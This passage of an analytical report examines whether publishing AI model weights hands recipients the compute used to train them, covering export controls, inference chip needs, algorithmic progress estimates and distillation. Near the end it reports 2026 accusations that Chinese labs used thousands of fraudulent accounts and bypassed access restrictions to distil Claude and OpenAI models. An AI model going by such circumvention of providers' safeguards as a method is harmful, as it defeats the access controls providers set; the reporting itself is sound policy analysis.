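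US export controls restrict memory as well as processing power. Heim points to the controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor. Huawei has a harder time getting it for its own chips because of these controls, and he thinks they probably affect deployment more than training.

Newer chips widen the gap again. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports 1,779 tokens a second per chip at the same speed per user and a peak of 15,868, more than five times the H200's. NVIDIA claims up to ten times the H200's performance for its GB200 system on Mistral Large 3, the previous model. But SemiAnalysis estimates that a million tokens cost $0.34 on the H200 and $0.35 on the B300 at 50 tokens a second per user. At that speed, a country without Blackwell chips needs more chips and electricity, but it doesn't necessarily pay more per token.

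### Cheaper inference

Better software also lets each chip generate more tokens, and much of that software is free. LMSYS described its system as the first open-source one to come close to DeepSeek's own throughput. The developers of vLLM, another free program for running models, later reported 2,200 tokens a second per H200 on a DeepSeek model. According to SemiAnalysis, both vLLM and LMSYS's SGLang could run V4-Pro as soon as it came out. A recipient therefore doesn't have to work out for itself how to serve a model efficiently.

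Smaller models help too. V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash matched V4-Pro on some tests with far fewer active parameters. Heim expects this trend to continue, so that a task that once took 500 chip-hours might take 100, and any given capability becomes easier to obtain.

These improvements make it steadily harder to keep a given use out of a country's reach. They do less to change the country's relative position, because a rival with a hundred times as many chips can run the same efficient software and do a hundred times as much. That gap matters to a company competing to sell AI services, but not to a ministry that wants to summarise its documents.

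### How many chips does each use need?

The table estimates how many H100s it would take to serve Mistral Large 4 to groups of different sizes. It assumes that each person gets twenty answers in an eight-hour day and that each chip produces 810 tokens a second, as in the large cluster. The last column shows the effect of longer reasoning.

| Users | Chips at 1,000 tokens per answer | Chips at 12,000 tokens per answer |
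|---|---|---|
| 50 analysts | 16 (the minimum) | 16 (the minimum) |
| A ministry of 50,000 | 43 | 520 |
| 1 million people | 860 | 10,000 |
| 100 million people | 86,000 | 1 million |

The third premise of the embodied-compute argument is largely correct for the analysts. Two servers give them nearly everything the model can do, and chip controls are unlikely to keep 16 chips out of a country when smugglers have moved tens of thousands. The premise also largely holds for a team that searches software for flaws or an institute that analyses confidential papers.

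The ministry can probably also manage, but 43 chips is an optimistic estimate because a small cluster gets less out of each chip. At the rate estimated for two servers, it would need about 150. Renting them would cost between $750,000 and $2.6 million a year, compared with $1.3 million for the same billion tokens a day from DeepSeek's own V4-Pro service. Downloading the model keeps the ministry's documents in the building, but it may not save any money.

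A public service that gave short answers to 100 million people would need about 115 times as many chips as a Chinese company can rent abroad without its supplier needing a licence. If the answers were long, it would need about as much computing power as all the dies that TSMC made for Huawei through the proxy company. Agents would increase demand further. A country would need about 260,000 H100s to give ten million workers one agent each, generating text throughout the working day, and having the weights for free would not reduce that number.

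## How fast does the compute in a published model lose value?

The fourth premise of the embodied-compute argument is that the benefit of a published model lasts long enough to matter. Weights don't wear out, but the compute needed to replace them falls as developers learn to reach the same capability with less. DeepSeek, for example, matched Llama 3.1 405B using less compute.

If methods improve at a steady pace, replacement compute falls exponentially:

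C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

C₀ is the compute it would take to train an equally good model on the day of release, t is the time since then in years, and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. If g is 3, a laboratory needs a third of the original compute after one year and a ninth after two. The half-life, or the time it takes for replacement compute to halve, depends only on g:

half-life in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

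Published estimates of g range from about 2 to 60. The table applies four of them to a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B used. On release day, a laboratory with 750 H100s would need just over five years to train an equivalent model.

| Yearly gain (g) | Half-life | Replacement compute after two years | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 months |
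| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 weeks |
| 16 | 3 months | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 week |
| 60 | 2 months | 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 12 hours |

A two-year-old model file still saves a small laboratory more than half a year of computing at the lowest of these rates, but only one night at the highest.

The highest rate can't last long for any one level of capability. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year for two more years, the training run would take about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in under three hours. It is hard to believe that a model could learn as many facts as Llama did with so little compute.

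### Why the estimates differ

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, where the test is how well a model predicts the next token. They started from a known formula for the prediction error of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

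error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. The paper adds yearly growth factors for N and D to this formula, as if newer methods gave every developer a larger model and more text than it really had. Under the 6ND rule, multiplying the two growth factors gives g. The median estimate is that the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This makes g about 2.7, which later writers round to 3.

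This estimate covers only pretraining in an earlier period, and it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, calls this assumption clearly false. It cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Other figures near 3 add little support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 from a study of AI prices. That study measures how cheaply companies can run models, which may improve at a different rate from training efficiency.

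Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they combined 38 of them to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same family, because a developer normally trains a whole family in the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's improvement in b through compute alone, a developer would need about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

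Only three model families, all of them Llama, had enough data, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. Llama 2 had a k of 0.20, which gave a yearly gain of 4, while Llama 3.1 had a k of 0.12, which gave 20. A lower k means that compute appears to help less, so the calculation attributes more of the improvement to better methods. Across the three families, the yearly gain ranged from 1 to 50.

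The highest figures measure only how quickly followers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, uses an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, MIRI found the first model to reach it, then every later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The slope of a line through these models gives the factor by which the compute needed for that score falls each year. The median was 16, and an average weighted toward scores with better data was 57, which MIRI rounds to 60.

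Catch-up is the right concept for replacement compute because both concern matching an existing model. But some of the lines run through only two or three models, and the individual slopes range from a factor of about 2 to 30,000 a year. Epoch AI gives an extreme example of how a slope can get so steep. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a yearly gain of 5^12, or a factor of about 244 million. Errors in the compute estimates also bias the method, because a model whose compute is underestimated can set a record, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out.

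In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. MIRI's author removed both models and got estimates of 16 and 44, and the critic withdrew that objection. The two then forecast how much less compute it would take to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model, a year later. The author predicted a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold. They disagreed more about the method's reliability than about the rate.

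The critic also pointed out that newer models may do well on benchmarks because their developers trained for them, and that reasoning models use more compute when they answer. MIRI's own example illustrates the second problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model was more expensive to use, because it cost about as much per token and wrote much longer answers. For a recipient with few chips, the extra compute needed for inference would offset part of the saving in training.

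Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency across all stages of training rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. Tenfold is a reasonable working figure, and at that rate the compute in a published model loses half its value every 3.6 months. After two years, the 4 × 10^25 FLOP in the example would be worth 4 × 10^23, or about 18 days on 750 H100s. Even a tenfold yearly gain is hard to explain by better model design alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a steady gain at that rate would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data.

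### Do small laboratories gain as much as large ones?

The formula uses a single g for models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tests this assumption by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations each saved less than half the compute, and all of them together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

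They then compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, the earlier design. The advantage of transformers grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for the compute frontier in 2023, gave a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or a factor of about 2.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. For a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold.

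If this is right, the replacement compute of large models falls faster than that of small ones. A laboratory with few chips would also benefit less from a new method than one with many, even if both read about it on the same day. Chip controls would then limit both how much a laboratory can compute and how much it gains from other people's research.

Past rates may also be a poor guide to how quickly today's models will lose value. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year simply because the runs get bigger, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Every serious laboratory already uses transformers, so a recipient can't make that switch again. A model published in 2026 could therefore hold its replacement value longer than the historical figures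 imply.

This conclusion is uncertain. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures extrapolate far beyond the tested sizes. The experiments also did not cover training data or RL. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains come from scale. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash matched V4-Pro on the company's own tests with far fewer active parameters, which also suggests that scale is not the main source of gains.

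### Counting the teacher's compute

Some of the efficiency that catch-up rates measure comes from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. This 33-fold reduction excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Producing both models took about 103% of the teacher's compute, and a developer that had neither trained nor obtained the teacher could not have made the student this way.

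The Rosetta Stone estimate excludes models that Ho and colleagues knew to be distilled, but developers often don't disclose distillation. MIRI deliberately included distilled models because, it argued, developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. A study of how methods improve should exclude the teacher model's contribution, but a study of how capabilities spread should include it.

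This creates a circularity in the embodied-compute argument. Suppose an official argues that publishing weights does little harm because other laboratories will soon be able to train an equal model with much less compute, and cites a gain of 60 a year. Part of that gain may come from those laboratories learning from published models, or from closed ones they can query. If they lost access to stronger models, the compute needed to replace the published model would fall more slowly, and the model would keep its value for longer.

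It is hard to say how much distillation matters. After one year, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP has a replacement compute of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the older rate of 3× per year, and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP at MIRI's median of 16× per year. The roughly fivefold difference also reflects RL, a more recent period and training aimed at benchmarks, so distillation probably accounts for only part of it.

### How long can a chip control delay a laboratory?

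*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including the companies that were already ahead, can train a better model for the same money.

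The dollar cost of matching a published model falls as hardware gets cheaper and methods improve. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years, which is a factor of about 1.4 a year. Better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, so together they cut the dollar cost by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Chip controls interfere mainly with the hardware gains, since methods spread more easily than chips.

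The access effect makes it possible to estimate the delay from a chip control. Suppose a laboratory has the same methods as the leader but only 1/r of the leader's training compute. It can match the leader's current model once methods have improved by a factor of r:

delay in years = ln r ÷ ln g

| Yearly gain (g) | Delay with a tenth of the leader's compute | Delay with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
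| 3 | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

The laboratory's wait is shorter if its own compute grows. If g is 3 and the laboratory starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, it waits 25 months if its compute stays fixed, but only about 15 if its compute doubles every year. The wait is longer if the leader keeps its best methods secret, because others then have to learn them from leaks or departing employees, or discover them independently.

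A control can preserve a lead even if it only delays competitors. By the time the laboratory matches the leader's old model, the same improvements have helped the leader train a better one. As long as the laboratory has a tenth of the leader's compute, it stays about the same distance behind. Pilz and colleagues expect the distance to grow if the largest companies keep increasing their budgets faster than everyone else.

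The leader's advantage shrinks if performance on a task reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute could improve them only slightly. On such a task, a laboratory subject to export controls eventually matches the leader, so the controls only delay it.

When a new model turns out to be good at something dangerous, the delay before others can train one like it gives the developer and governments some time to prepare. They can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software, for example. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

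They treat publishing a model's parameters as a separate way for capabilities to spread. A laboratory with enough chips for inference then has to wait only until somebody publishes a model of that quality.

### An old model still works

A model doesn't become less capable when the compute needed to replace it falls. If a ministry downloads V4-Pro in 2026 and keeps suitable hardware, the model will summarise a document just as well in 2030. It won't know about events after its training, but the ministry can include newer information in the prompt. By then a better model may take little compute to train, but the ministry may have no reason to switch.

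A model's age matters more to a company whose rivals can sell a newer one. In security, an old model can still find the same flaws in an old version of a program, but the program's developers may have used a newer model to find and fix them first.

A short half-life does not remove a published model's dangerous abilities. If the model can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so when training an equivalent model takes almost no compute. By then more people can also train such a model, so withholding the original file would do less to stop them.

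### How far behind are the best open models?

The second way a model ages is by falling behind newer ones, and an open model is usually behind the best closed ones when its weights are released. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

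CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag. It tested V4-Pro in April 2026 and judged the model about eight months behind the frontier. In July, according to National Law Review, it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model about six months older.

The lag between open and closed models also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind.

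GLM-5.2's estimated lag behind closed models depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares it with the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used average of benchmarks. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, a little over half the lag that CAISI found.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret. Some of these companies may run the models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

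The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose an open model comes out 3.4 months after the first closed model of the same quality, and no better open model appears for another four months. Just before the next release, the best open model is 7.4 months behind. The average lag over the whole period is therefore longer than the lag on release day. Four to eight months is a fair range for the lag in general capability, and the private tests are a reason to favour the upper half.

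CAISI's result also allows a rough check on the catch-up rate. GPT-5 was among the frontier models eight months before V4-Pro came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took a fifth of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 10^26. V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth as much. A tenfold reduction in eight months is equivalent to about 32-fold a year, in the middle of MIRI's range. This compares only one pair of models, the V4-Pro figure leaves out RL, and DeepSeek may have learned from the outputs of stronger models.

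Open models lag behind the leader's, which limits how much time a published model can save. If g is 16, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would need ten months to match the leader's current model. An open model of the same quality that appears after six months saves it four months. If g is 3, the laboratory would need 25 months, so the same open model saves it 19 months.

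## How does distillation from an open-weight teacher pass training compute on?

A laboratory can also distil a published model, the teacher, into its own student model. The student is usually smaller and takes less compute to run, but it can learn skills that the teacher's developer needed a great deal of RL to produce. How much compute this saves depends on the method and on what the laboratory already has.

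### Training on the teacher's answers

The simplest method needs only text. The laboratory collects prompts, has the teacher answer each one several times and throws out the bad answers. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in pretraining.

DeepSeek made six students from R1 this way. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a training set of about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. For the reasoning examples, DeepSeek kept only correct answers and removed those that were hard to read, such as ones that mixed languages. It then trained models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families for two or three passes through the whole set.

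### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A sampled answer shows which token the teacher picked, but not how likely the alternatives were. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90% to "Canberra", 8% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana". A student trained on these probabilities learns the answer and also that "Sydney" is a more reasonable mistake than "banana".

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the usual loss for one token, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

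loss = −τ² × Σ pₐ × log qₐ

Here pₐ is the teacher's probability for token a, qₐ is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The symbol τ stands for the temperature, which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. A model first computes a raw score z for each token, then converts the scores to probabilities:

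pₐ = exp(zₐ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z_b ÷ τ)

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student learns more from the teacher's less likely choices. A higher temperature also shrinks each training adjustment, which the τ² in the loss roughly offsets. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1.

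Storing the teacher's full probabilities takes a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, DeepSeek's training set for the R1 students would grow to about 860 terabytes. It is often easier to run the teacher alongside the student, or to store only the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

### Grading the student's own attempts

A student trained only on the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes, so when it later works alone, one bad step can lead to another. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) addresses this by having the student write the attempts and the teacher give its probabilities at every position. DeepSeek later merged V4's specialist models in the same way.

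*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes a common version that rewards each token the student wrote:

reward = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −2.3, and the update makes that token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the reward is about +0.5. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that this is a simple form of RL in which every token gets its own reward.

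Each attempt in on-policy distillation takes about as much compute as in ordinary RL. With R1 as the teacher and a student of 32 billion parameters, generating a token, running the teacher on it and training on it take about 330 billion FLOP, while RL by R1-Zero's method would take 320 billion. On-policy distillation therefore saves compute only if the student needs fewer attempts. The teacher's share of the work suits the chips well, though, because the teacher only processes finished attempts.

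The method also has practical limits. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) assumes that teacher and student share a vocabulary, but models from different companies often split text into tokens differently. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* finds that the teacher's guidance gets less reliable as the student's attempt gets longer. To save computation, *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares teacher and student on only the 16 tokens the student rates most likely at each position, so a token outside those 16 has no effect on the loss, even if the teacher strongly prefers it.

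### What the weights add

A customer who uses a teacher model through a company's API gets text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. Someone who holds the weights can compute the teacher's probability for every possible next token in any text, including text the student wrote. They can also train the student to match the teacher's internal states, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. No company can close their account or limit how much they use the model.

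The distiller has to supply the chips to run the teacher, and may not save much money over buying outputs from a service. The training set for the R1 students contains about 4.3 billion tokens. Buying that many output tokens would cost about $15,000 at V4-Pro's list price and $130,000 at GPT-5.5's. DeepSeek created the data with 5,000 chip-hours, which it valued at $10,000. Compared with using a cheap service, holding the weights mainly gives the distiller additional methods and freedom from the seller's rules.

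Small organisations can also obtain the chips. The recipient with two H100 servers could generate about 330 million tokens a day, which would complete the whole set in 13 days.

### R1's student against RL

DeepSeek also compared distillation with RL on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy on the 800,000 examples and gave another more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, coding and science problems. The table shows the scores of both copies and R1, in percent.

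| Test | RL only | Distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy did better than the RL copy on every test. It also came within ten points of R1, which has about twenty times as many parameters. DeepSeek concluded that a small model trained with RL might need enormous computing power and still not match a distilled one.

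Later results are mixed. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a student trained on fewer than 1,000 of R1's answers to past AIME problems outperformed RL-only models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The answers were unfiltered, and about 15% were wrong. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the reverse for a model trained with DAPO, a strong RL recipe. That model averaged 93.6% on reasoning tests, compared with 91.4% for the R1 student. Both models scored at least 90% on every test, so the tests may have been too easy to separate them. A weaker RL recipe averaged 85.1%. DeepSeek's comparison therefore shows that distillation beat one RL recipe, and better recipes have narrowed or closed the gap.

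The result with fewer than 1,000 answers also suggests that Qwen2.5-32B already had much of the ability it needed. If the answers averaged 12,000 tokens, training on 1,000 of them five times would take about ten H100-hours. That is very little compute for teaching a model new mathematics, but it might be enough to teach it to check its work and try another approach. Yue and colleagues' view that RL mostly draws out what a base model can already do may also apply to this kind of distillation.

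### The compute account

The 804,745 examples in DeepSeek's set averaged 5,355 tokens. Treating R1 as the source of all of them, the generation took:

2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP

At two and a half passes through the examples, the middle of DeepSeek's range, training the student took:

6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × 2.5 ≈ 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP

DeepSeek doesn't give the length of the attempts in the RL run on Qwen2.5-32B. If the attempts were as long as the training examples, the run used about 8.8 × 10^21 FLOP on about 27 billion tokens.

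The table converts these figures to chip-hours. DeepSeek reported the 5,000 hours for generating the answers. The RL estimate uses the rate implied by R1-Zero's training, and the figure for pretraining the student's base model assumes Alibaba used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V3.

| Step | FLOP | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers | 3.2 × 10^20 | 5,000 |
| Training the student on them | 2.1 × 10^21 | 1,700 |
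| RL on the same base model | 8.8 × 10^21 | 37,000 |
| Pretraining the student's base model | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.4 million |
| Pretraining the teacher's base model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 million |

Generating the answers took more chip-hours than training on them, although it took far fewer FLOP. At the speed of DeepSeek's public service, generating 4.3 billion tokens would take only about 1,100 chip-hours. Much of the remaining generation time probably went to answers that DeepSeek threw away.

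Distillation took a total of about 6,700 chip-hours, less than a fifth of the estimate for RL. The difference is roughly 30,000 chip-hours, which 750 H100s could complete in only about 40 hours. But that figure understates the saving, because the RL run produced a much weaker model. Developing R1's skills took DeepSeek 147,000 chip-hours, along with the problems, the graders and the failed experiments, and a distiller can skip nearly all of that.

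The student does not receive V3's pretraining, which accounts for most of the compute behind R1, because it starts from a separately pretrained model. DeepSeek's experiment used a model that Alibaba had already published. A laboratory that had to pretrain that model itself would need more than four months on 750 H100s before it could start the nine hours of distillation. Counting the teacher's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP as compute the distiller saved would greatly overstate the saving.

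Because both models can be downloaded, the recipient with two servers could generate the answers and train the student in under three weeks, or in about a month if it had to discard half the answers. Chip controls are very unlikely to prevent a project this small.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Distillation can also replace part of pretraining, which is where most of the compute goes. Busbridge and colleagues studied this with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured how well each student predicted ordinary text, and found that its error followed a formula of this form:

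student's error = teacher's error + gap factor × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

N and D are the numbers of student parameters and training tokens, as in the formula for ordinary pretraining, and the other letters are constants. Using a larger student or more tokens shrinks the second term and brings the student closer to its teacher. The teacher's size and training affect the student only through the teacher's error.

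The gap factor depends on how much better the teacher is than the student could become by ordinary training. As the teacher improves, its error falls, but the gap factor rises because a strong teacher is harder for a weak student to imitate. Beyond a certain point, the rise in the gap factor outweighs the fall in the teacher's error, and a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Someone who wants a very small model may do better with an older or smaller teacher than with V4-Pro.

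Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation is worth the compute. In a simplified form, the total cost is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N_student × D_student + 2 × N_teacher × D_student + 6 × N_teacher × D_teacher

Distillation uses compute to train the student, to get the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, and to train the teacher. If a developer wants only one student and has to train the teacher first, ordinary training gives a better model for the same total compute. If the teacher already exists, distillation works better up to a certain compute budget, which is higher for larger students. Given enough data and compute, ordinary training always catches up.

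Publishing a teacher's weights removes the third term, the compute needed to train the teacher, for everyone who downloads them. Distillation then becomes worthwhile for laboratories that could never have trained the teacher, and for those that could have but would have gained nothing by training it themselves.

The second term remains, and in pretraining it is large. If V4-Pro taught a student of 32 billion parameters, producing the teacher's probabilities would take about half as much compute as training the student. For 15 trillion tokens, the two together would take about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or more than six months on 750 H100s. The laboratory would save compute only if the student needed far fewer tokens than in ordinary training. Google has had good results using distillation to pretrain its Gemma and Gemini models, but Busbridge and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which distillation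 produced weaker models.

These results are less certain for large models. The largest model in the study was far smaller than today's best open models, and predicting ordinary text is a different task from solving problems. The findings fit the R1 account, in which a distiller saved a great deal of post-training but still depended on someone else's pretraining.

### What the student doesn't get

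Distillation works best for the skills the examples cover. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.0% for Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA Diamond, which also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, it scored 33.8% and Claude 65.0%. Three-quarters of the training examples were about mathematics or programming, and only about 1% about science.

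A small student also can't acquire most of its teacher's knowledge. V3's pretraining text was more than 3,000 times as long as the student's training set. The student's base model matters too. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student, built on Llama, scored slightly lower on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter one built on Qwen.

Students rarely surpass their teachers in every respect. In some of Busbridge and colleagues' runs, though, the student predicted text better than its teacher. A laboratory can also continue with its own RL after distillation, which DeepSeek expected would improve its students substantially but left to others. DeepSeek also wrote that going beyond current limits might still require stronger base models and more RL. A laboratory that wants to overtake its teacher therefore needs chips for its own training.

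Students can also copy a teacher's errors. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested this with a teacher trained to cut some lists short, which it did in 8.0% of samples. Whether the student copied the error depended on which form of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, it was trained to reduce. Forward KL gives most weight to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, and 84 steps of training with it transferred 7.1 of the teacher's 8.0 percentage points of error to the student. Reverse KL, which underlies the per-token reward described earlier, gives most weight to tokens to which the student assigns high probability. A student trained with it made the error in none of 2,400 samples.

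Reverse KL probably has a drawback for the same reason. If a student almost never produces a token, reverse KL does little to make that token more likely, whether it is a mistake or the first step of a method the student needs to learn.

### The accusations of 2026

A laboratory can also distil a closed model by training on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic called distillation itself a legitimate method that leading companies routinely use on their own models.

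OpenAI made a similar accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect model outputs systematically.

In July, the accusations extended to Kimi K3. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used similar hardware in Thailand.

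Some of the public evidence came from K3's own answers. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, describes a widely shared screenshot in which the model called itself Claude. It also cites an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that found K3 did this in a significant share of answers. Such answers are consistent with distillation, but a model could also learn to call itself Claude from copies of Claude's answers on the web.

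Moonshot denied the accusation. AskFuzz's *China uses US AI models for military defense systems*, which summarises a Reuters report, says the company attributed K3 to its own advances. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and some highlighted K3's technical innovations. Other experts cited by Hamit doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together. The government has not published the information behind its claim, so outsiders can't tell how much Claude contributed to K3.

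### Did distillation replace chips?

TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* makes the claim most strongly, saying that distillation does not need the controlled chips because somebody else has already paid for the expensive part. Just Security claims only that engineering alone does not explain the apparent efficiency of Chinese models.

The claim is largely right for small, specialised models. A Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline describes Chinese military researchers using the outputs of powerful models to train smaller ones that they can run locally. The models distilled from R1 show how little compute this can take.

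A second Reuters investigation, carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, with Beijing's encouragement. In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

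Reuters concluded that the practice could undercut the chip controls, but wrote that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

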